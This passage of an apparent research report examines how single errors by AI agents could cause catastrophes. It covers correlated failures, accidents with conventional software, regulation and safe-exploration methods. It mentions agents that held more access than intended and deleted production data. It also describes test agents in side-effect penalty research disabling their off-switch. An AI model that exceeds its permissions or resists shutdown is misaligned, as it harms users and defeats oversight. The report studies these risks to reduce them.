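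### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Older industries have set numerical limits for dangerous failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets lower probability limits for failures with more severe effects. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shut-downs, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the hourly figures for systems that operate continuously or often, as listed in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

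| Field | Category | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Aviation | Major: distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Aviation | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Aviation | Catastrophic: multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion or less |
| Industry | SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
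| Industry | SIL 2 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| Industry | SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Industry | SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The aviation limits depend on how bad the outcome would be, while the industrial level depends on how much a safety system must reduce an existing risk. IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, gives the example of a hazard that would kill someone about once in ten years. A SIL 1 system that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce this to once in 800 years.

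The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a less demanding target. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 potentially fatal failure conditions, so each was allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

An agent that takes ten actions an hour with the illustrative error rate of one in 10,000 would make about one destructive error per 1,000 hours. In an aircraft, that rate might be acceptable if the worst result were minor, but it would be a million times too high if the result were catastrophic. The agent's permissions therefore largely determine which limit applies. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that the regulator never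 expects it to happen. A permission that allowed one wrong command to kill people would break this rule even if the agent hardly ever made mistakes.

Testing alone cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Simulation can speed up testing for systems that act rarely, but only if the simulated conditions match the real ones.

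Engineers combine several protections, all of which would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. If two protections each fail once in 100,000 cases, both fail together once in 10 billion cases, provided the failures are independent.

### Copies that fail together

It is reasonable to assume that parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies wear out independently, but much less reasonable to assume that software errors are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on every output, where each program has a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the programs run once a second and their errors are independent, the voting system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing within an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

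Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two similar studies of programs written by AI. One repeated the original experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and again found substantial shared failure. In the other, a majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

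Many agents run on the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes to Kleinberg and Raghavan the point that institutions using one classification algorithm make perfectly correlated errors. Language models vary between runs, so their copies should agree less than that. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.7 between the errors of agents that ran on the same small model and answered the same questions. They convert a correlation ρ among N agents into an equivalent number of independent agents:

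N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.4, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2. Using several suppliers therefore helps less than it might seem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Begin and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation, and their figures don't measure how often agents would delete data together.

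If a model always misreads a certain file format, every copy that opens a file in that format will make the same mistake. Errors that vary at random between runs are closer to independent, but erratic agents can still fail together when they all face the same hazard. In the reconstruction described earlier, where a project's tests ran on live data, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions. If an update to a popular tool created that hazard at 1,000 firms on one day, about 500 could lose their records.

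Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent's error. The expected total loss is $10 million a year, however the errors are related. The distribution of the total is very different in these three cases:

| How the firms fail | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing $400 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $3 million | over 99.99% | practically zero |
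| In 1% of years, a shared hazard hits each firm with a 50% chance | $10 million | $49 million | 99.4% | 1% |
| All together or not at all | $10 million | $99 million | 1% | 1% |

In the second case, the firms' other errors are rare enough to keep the average at $10 million. An insurer with $50 million in reserve would almost never run out of money in the first case, but would run out about once a century in the other two. When all the firms fail together, the loss is $1 billion, even though no firm loses more than $1 million.

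Correlation can thus make both a year without accidents and an enormous loss more likely. It also makes it hard to calculate the chance that at least one of many agents fails. If ten agents each have the 9% risk from Bouke's first example, the chance that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is 62% if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. A long period without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety if the agents share a model and tools, because a situation in which they would all fail may not have occurred yet.

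## Could a single error cause a catastrophe?

### The case for doubt

The known accidents so far give little reason to expect that an agent's mistake will cause a catastrophe. They have destroyed files, cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars each, and taken one cloud service offline in one region. Backups have often undone the damage, as they did for Replit and PocketOS.

An erratic agent also seems badly suited to doing great harm. Building a weapon or defrauding a bank over several months takes hundreds of correct steps, and an agent that keeps losing track of what it is doing will usually fail. If it got each step right 99% of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would complete a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

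This argument is sound for harms that need sustained effort, but other harms need only one command that a system carries out because the sender has permission. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's production data with a single request. Inconsistency gives no protection against this kind of harm, because an agent can cause it even if it behaves well in every other action. Backups help only with harm to data, not with harms such as a patient's death during an outage.

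An agent doesn't need much intelligence to send a harmful command, and a weak model does as much damage as a strong one if both send the same command with the same credential. Capability matters mainly because people grant wider permissions to more capable agents. A firm would probably not let an agent that fails half its tasks run a production system, but it might trust one that fails 1% of them. If an agent's error rate falls tenfold and its owner then gives it access to systems worth a hundred times as much, the expected loss per action rises tenfold. A more capable agent may also gain authority by finding a credential that nobody meant to give it.

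None of this proves that a single command could do a billion dollars of damage. Engineers try not to build systems in which that is possible, and aviation rules forbid it in almost all cases. Accidents with ordinary software show how well engineers have succeeded outside aviation.

### Three accidents with ordinary software

No AI agent caused any of the following accidents. The programs involved were conventional ones that followed fixed instructions.

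On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error that ran for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US market regulator, describes the cause. Knight had installed new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the setting meant to activate the new feature activated an old one that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old feature used a running count of the shares already traded to determine when to stop. Knight had moved that count to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the feature, so the server kept sending orders.

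The router produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The losses pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

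The second accident began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers that ran its monitoring software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to read a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software had never needed to read it. The tool that checked new files treated all 21 inputs as available, so it approved this one. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

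CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file did not repair these devices, so someone had to fix each one by hand. About 99% of the monitoring software was back online by 29 July.

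The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage would cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion and that the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion, Semafor reported. Delta Air Lines put its loss at more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024). Even the worldwide figure comes to less than $2,000 per device, and the total was large because one file reached so many computers at once.

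In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned US hospitals' internet services and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were direct patient services, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but some lasted more than two days. The study did not measure injuries or deaths.

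The third accident, at AWS, began late on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia. It involved DNS, the system that translates a service's name into the addresses of its servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three copies of a program that kept the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. The copies ran independently so that one could take over if another failed. One copy ran unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but before it installed its list, another copy installed a much newer one, which the slow copy then overwrote. The other copy then deleted the slow copy's list as outdated, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

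The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to, which took about two and a half hours. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was down. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, work piled up faster than the system could finish it, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because the network settings of new servers had not yet arrived. AWS did not estimate the financial loss in its account.

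All three programs were authorized to do what they did, and they acted faster than people could diagnose the problem. An agent with the same authority could have made the same changes. The CrowdStrike outage probably reached the threshold of a billion dollars in irreparable harm, since restoring the computers did not restore cancelled flights or lost business. So a single error in ordinary software can cause a catastrophe, at least a financial one.

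"A single error" is still a simplification. One mistake was enough in these accidents because other protections were missing or had already failed. CrowdStrike attributes its crash to a combination of defects, and fairly cheap precautions could have prevented or limited each accident. The SEC believes that a simple second check would have found the server Knight missed. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, but did not do so for the type of file that caused the crash.

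### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system will have serious accidents, however carefully people run it, if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into such systems, not because they are frequent. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so people have no time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts anything else, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow's main example of a system with both properties was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979.

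The AWS failure fits this theory well. The three copies of the update program were a safety measure, and the failure came from an unforeseen interaction between two of them. Perrow had warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

Critics object that the theory excuses bad management. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued that complexity and coupling are too vaguely defined to measure, and that the theory explains only a small share of major accidents. He attributed most major accidents to ignored warnings and poor organisation. Researchers at Berkeley found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are both complex and tightly coupled, had remarkably few serious accidents.

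The Knight case supports the critics. Knight's staff received warnings, and the firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, Knight responded by fixing that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. A better-run firm would probably have avoided the loss in 2012.

For AI agents, whether they make a system more complex or more tightly coupled matters more than whether accidents are inevitable. An agent that chooses its own steps adds interactions that nobody planned, and it can act on the result of one step before anyone has looked at it. How much this matters depends on the setting.

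### Cloud infrastructure

Agents already have considerable authority over cloud systems. Kiro and the PocketOS agent both had more access than anyone intended, which suggests that intended permissions are a poor guide to actual ones.

Several barriers can still limit the damage from a single error. Cloud companies divide their systems into regions. During the AWS failure, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Hosting companies may also hold backups that customers and their agents cannot reach. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit works whether the mistaken instruction comes from a program, a person or an agent.

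But the barriers are not fully independent. The DynamoDB failure also disabled internal tools that AWS needed for the repair. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not log in to Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because it relied on a login system in Virginia.

The worst plausible error would be a bad change to something that many customers share, such as an address system, a login service or an automatic update. It could take a large region offline for a day or more and, judging by the CrowdStrike estimates, cost billions of dollars. People might die if hospitals or emergency services lost their systems. An error is much less likely to permanently destroy data across a whole provider, because it would also have to reach the separate copies. Of the four settings considered here, this one has the clearest route to a billion-dollar accident, because agents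 already work there and single faults in ordinary software have already spread widely.

### Payments and markets

In the known payment accidents, the agent controlled either a user's payment card or its own cryptocurrency wallet, so the loss could not exceed the card's limit or the wallet's balance. None of these agents had a broker's direct access to an exchange, so the accidents provide little evidence about what would happen if an agent had the authority of Knight's router.

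An SEC rule adopted in 2010 requires US brokers with such access to have controls that block erroneous orders and stop trading beyond preset limits on credit and capital. The duty falls on the broker, so it would still apply if an AI agent replaced a conventional program. But the rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the company's controls and concluded that they complied, without considering whether the router might malfunction.

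Knight lost about $10 million a minute while the error ran. At that rate, losing a billion dollars would have taken more than an hour and a half, and Knight was close to bankruptcy after losing half that. A firm's capital thus limits what its agent can lose, although its lenders and trading partners bear any loss beyond that. Part of a trading loss is also someone else's gain. The SEC notes that Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones.

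The worst plausible error by one agent would therefore ruin the firm that runs it. A catastrophe would require an agent at a very large institution, a failure of the payment system, or many agents making the same mistake at once. The last possibility is the most worrying, because each firm could stay within its own limits while the firms' combined orders moved the market.

### Power and industrial control

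Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as power generation, water treatment or chemical production. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives joint advice from nine security agencies in seven countries on using AI in these systems.

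The guidance sorts industrial systems into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business networks at the top. Machine learning at the lower levels typically means predictive models, such as those that detect unusual readings. Language models typically work at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. An agent there can misjudge a maintenance schedule but cannot open a valve. But the guidance, which dates from December 2025, also describes vendors building more AI into industrial devices, so this separation may weaken.

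The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recommend that plants send data to the AI system without giving it permanent access to their systems, and that a person be involved whenever AI controls equipment. If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, which is close to Perrow's argument. The guidance is voluntary, so some plants may not follow it.

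Human oversight can weaken even where the AI only gives advice. Operators who rely on it may lose the skill to run equipment manually, and false alarms may distract them. The guidance describes a fictional plant that uses AI to predict generator failures, but the only risk it lists for a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early. Missing a part that is about to fail would be more dangerous.

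The worst plausible error here would cause a widespread power cut or release a toxic chemical, either of which could kill many people before anyone restored control. If plants follow the guidance, such an error would also have to get past an operator and the plant's conventional safety systems. A language model on a business network is therefore several failures away from causing a catastrophe. An agent that directly controls equipment would be much closer, especially if it could also switch off the safety systems.

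### Military decisions

Language models are entering defence work, mainly to provide analysis and advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its list omits Israel and North Korea. These statements cover only nuclear weapons, so they leave open how much authority an agent may have over conventional ones. Models may also shape the options that reach a human decision-maker.

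Jensen and colleagues tested how consistently AI models give advice on nuclear policy. They wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and by adding sentences, such as one saying that the country's survival was at stake. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of actions. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their responses. Most of these were threats, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of responses.

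An adviser's inconsistency could matter if it recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, particularly if an official asks only once and never sees the variation. The test had no correct answers, though, so its results show that the models were inconsistent but not how often they were wrong. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options on every run, which may have changed some answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), an earlier test that let models write their own recommendations, also found large differences between responses. The differences shrank when the models had to react to a specific incident, possibly because there were fewer reasonable choices.

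In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorised act. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, while its opponent saw an attack or a threat. Across the games, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew.

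Payne built the accidents into the simulation, so its results don't show how often a real agent would make one. Human leaders might also respond more cautiously than the models did. But the design shows why a military error is hard to reverse. Once the other side has reacted, withdrawing the original order does not restore the earlier situation.

The worst plausible error is a false report of an attack that officials accept because they have only minutes to decide. It could kill more people than an error in any of the other settings. As long as states keep their promises, humans would have to agree before anyone acted on the report, so the danger depends on whether officials have the time and information to question a model's output.

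### Would an accident count under California's law?

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Unlike the definition used so far, this one applies whether or not the harm can be repaired.

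Size alone is not enough, however. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an agent with a valid credential mistakes a production system for a test copy and destroys $2 billion worth of data. Read literally, the definition excludes this accident, although the loss could be large enough, since the law counts intangible property. The agent did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. The listed crimes generally require some form of intent, and a mistaken deletion with authorised access is not a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. An accidental shutdown that killed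 60 hospital patients would probably be excluded for the same reasons.

The answer is less clear for overeager agents. If an agent used a credential nobody had given it, or kept deleting after its user ordered it to stop, a regulator could argue that it had evaded control. The property requirement might also exclude losses like those from the CrowdStrike outage, many of which came from interrupted business. Because the definition leaves out lawful federal government activity, it would not cover most accidents in US military use.

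SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control of an advanced model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The hospital shutdown might qualify if "loss of control" covers an agent that acts by mistake, but the law's list of definitions does not explain the term. The deletion would not qualify under that heading because it injured nobody. The legislature's stated reasons for the law mention catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious use, but a developer could comply with the definition without ever assessing the risk that its model deletes the wrong database.

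## How can a learner avoid mistakes it cannot recover from?

Engineers usually make a system safer by studying its failures and fixing the causes, but that is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Reinforcement learning researchers began studying this problem, which they call safe exploration, long before language-model agents existed. They have tested their methods mostly on simulated robots and simple puzzles.

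### Why trial and error assumes recovery

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A program that starts with no information about its environment has to try actions to learn their effects. A bad choice does little harm if the program can return to the earlier state and choose differently.

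Most of the theory therefore assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning the learner can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them properly.

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the learner can press only one of them, once. One button leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The learner doesn't know which is which, so it presses the left button with some probability q. It ends up in the zero state with probability 1 − q if the left button is the good one, and with probability q if the right button is. These two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever q the learner chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of ending up in the zero state on one of the two possible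 machines.

If a third button gave a safe reward of 0.5 forever, the learner could avoid the trap by choosing it, but would then never find the button that gives 1. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner can solve this problem only with information that doesn't come from pressing buttons, such as prior knowledge of the machine or advice from someone who knows it.

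### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let a learner explore only where it will probably be able to return. Suppose it follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at an unknown time, and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies:

P(the learner gets back to its starting state) ≥ δ

The probability of return accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about its environment, so it can be below 100% even when a way back exists. For example, a rover might know that exactly one of two paths leads out of a crater, but not which one. If it has enough power to try only one path, its chance of return is 50%.

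Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently, but that also rules out some safe routes. They tested it on a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees.

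| Required chance of return | Information gained about the terrain (reduction in entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the rover with the most cautious setting in the table. Among the cautious rovers, those that took more risk learned more. No route guaranteed that the rover could return, and a 98% requirement still allows a one-in-50 chance of losing it. The guarantee also depends on the learner's initial beliefs, which came from satellite measurements of the terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a method that offers similar guarantees with less computation. The method expands outwards from a set of states known to be safe, but someone has to supply that set.

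Part of Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm solves a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way of adding safety limits to reinforcement learning. The learner looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, so the limit d applies to an average. With a limit of 1, the learner may choose a policy that has a cost of 1 in every run, or one that has a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the remaining 1%. A designer can get closer to a safety guarantee by setting the cost at 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, because the expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe. But the designer must define catastrophe in advance in a way that covers every case, and the remaining risk accumulates over many runs.

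The learner may also not know at first which actions are costly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examined two algorithms that provably respect limits they have to discover. Both assume that the learner already knows one policy that is safe by a margin, that it can observe the costs, and that something periodically resets it to the start.

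### Learning which actions can be undone

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy puts everything back so that the learner can practise again without a person's help. Before the forward policy takes an action a in state s, the program looks up Q_reset(s, a), its estimate of how well a reset would go afterwards. It cancels the action and starts the reset if:

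Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

When the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, Q_reset is the estimated probability of getting back. In a small grid with some inescapable squares, raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual rescues by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated robot arm that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way and needed half as many rescues.

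The method is weakest at the start, when the estimates are poor. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed rescue. Their method also treats all rescues as equally bad, whether a robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility from the order of events. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell summarise the idea, if one state always comes before another, the learner can infer that it cannot return from the later state to the earlier one. In recordings of a kitchen, for example, whole eggs come before broken ones, but open doors come before closed ones about as often as after them. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the method trains a model to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than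 the reverse. Nobody has to label the irreversible actions, because the recordings already contain the order of events.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for considering only a fixed window of time, so that it can miss a way back that takes many steps, and for applying a single threshold to every action, which someone has to retune for each new environment. Recordings can also mislead the learner. If they come from a company that restores deleted files every week, deletion will look reversible, and the learner could destroy the files of a company without backups.

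### Penalising lost options

Even a learner that does its task well may break a vase in its way. Designers can't list everything it must leave intact, so two research groups proposed a general penalty for actions that change what the agent could do afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) extends this to the agent's ability to achieve a variety of goals, and calls the method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

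A small puzzle shows how both penalties work. A crate stands in the middle row and second column of a room three squares high and four wide. A robot can walk around the crate and push it, but can't pull it. At the start, the robot can get the crate to any of the 12 squares. On its shortest route to the exit, the robot pushes the crate down against the bottom wall. It can't get behind the crate to push it up again, so the crate can now reach only the four squares of the bottom row. On a slightly longer route, the robot pushes the crate one square to the right, and the crate can still reach all 12 squares.

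Relative reachability compares the state s after the action with a baseline state s′, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Let R(x; y) be the probability that the agent can get from state x to state y if it tries. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set S:

d = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S

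This example counts only the crate's 12 possible positions as states, to keep the numbers small. Pushing the crate down makes eight of them unreachable, so the penalty is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Pushing it right makes none unreachable, so the penalty is 0.

For AUP, the designer chooses some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

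penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, one for each corner, and each is worth 1 if the robot gets the crate into that corner, however long that takes. If the robot does nothing, it could still achieve any of them, so the scale is 4. Pushing the crate down puts the two upper corners out of reach, which gives a penalty of 2, or 0.5 after scaling. Pushing it right gives a penalty of 0. Suppose also that the short route earns a task reward of 1, the longer one earns 0.9, and both methods give the penalty a weight of 0.5. The totals are then as follows.

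| Route | Task reward | Total with relative reachability | Total with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the crate down | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Push the crate right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot takes the longer route under both methods. With a weight of 0.1, the short route would total 0.93 or 0.95, and the robot would push the crate against the wall. So the designer still has to decide how much a side effect matters compared with the task.

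Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar crate puzzle and found that both measures led the agent to choose the safer route. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline exactly, failed. Neither push was exactly reversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the crate, so both received the maximum penalty. Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about, and that five randomly generated goals were enough in their puzzles. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since a broken machine gets in the way of most things anyone might want to do with it.

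The baseline that a side-effect penalty uses for comparison matters as much as the penalty's formula. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. When the penalty compared each state with the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. When the penalty compared each state with a world in which the agent had never acted, a different agent earned its reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it broke. Comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems.

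That comparison can still miss delayed effects, which caused one version of AUP to fail. Turner and colleagues built a puzzle in which the agent shuts down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. They wanted the penalty to discourage the agent from disabling the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1 ÷ 0.004, or 250. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250, and the agent disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues propose simulating several further steps of inaction so that the penalty reflects the full difference.

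An agent using relative reachability also disabled its off-switch in tests that penalised only lost options and used permanent inaction as the baseline, because staying on didn't remove any options. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider infeasible for anything more complex than a grid puzzle. Both methods also need a harmless way to do nothing. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty by comparison.

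### Where endless exploration leads

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies learners that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is fairly weak, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could from inside the trap.

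A theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, any event the agent might cause will, with probability 1, either happen or eventually stop being something the agent has recurring opportunities to cause. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

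The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action it repeatedly has the chance to try, including those that could destroy it. Suppose it tried one of them only a finite number of times. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that never made that try would fall short of the best possible result there, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The second step is to calculate the agent's chance of survival. If each dangerous try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n such tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows.

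The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality and stops exploring when the likely benefit no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this choice reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and deciding not to try.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control falls to 0. This result requires that Mentee's initial hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the mentor be safe to imitate. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes, because an experienced person may never take certain dangerous actions,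 yet may fail to recognise them as dangerous when someone else proposes them.

### Asking for help less and less often

Plaut, Zhu and Russell worked out when a learner can avoid catastrophe with only occasional help. At each step t the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a probability μ_t of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities, and the learner's regret is the gap between its chance and the mentor's:

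regret = (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the mentor) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the learner)

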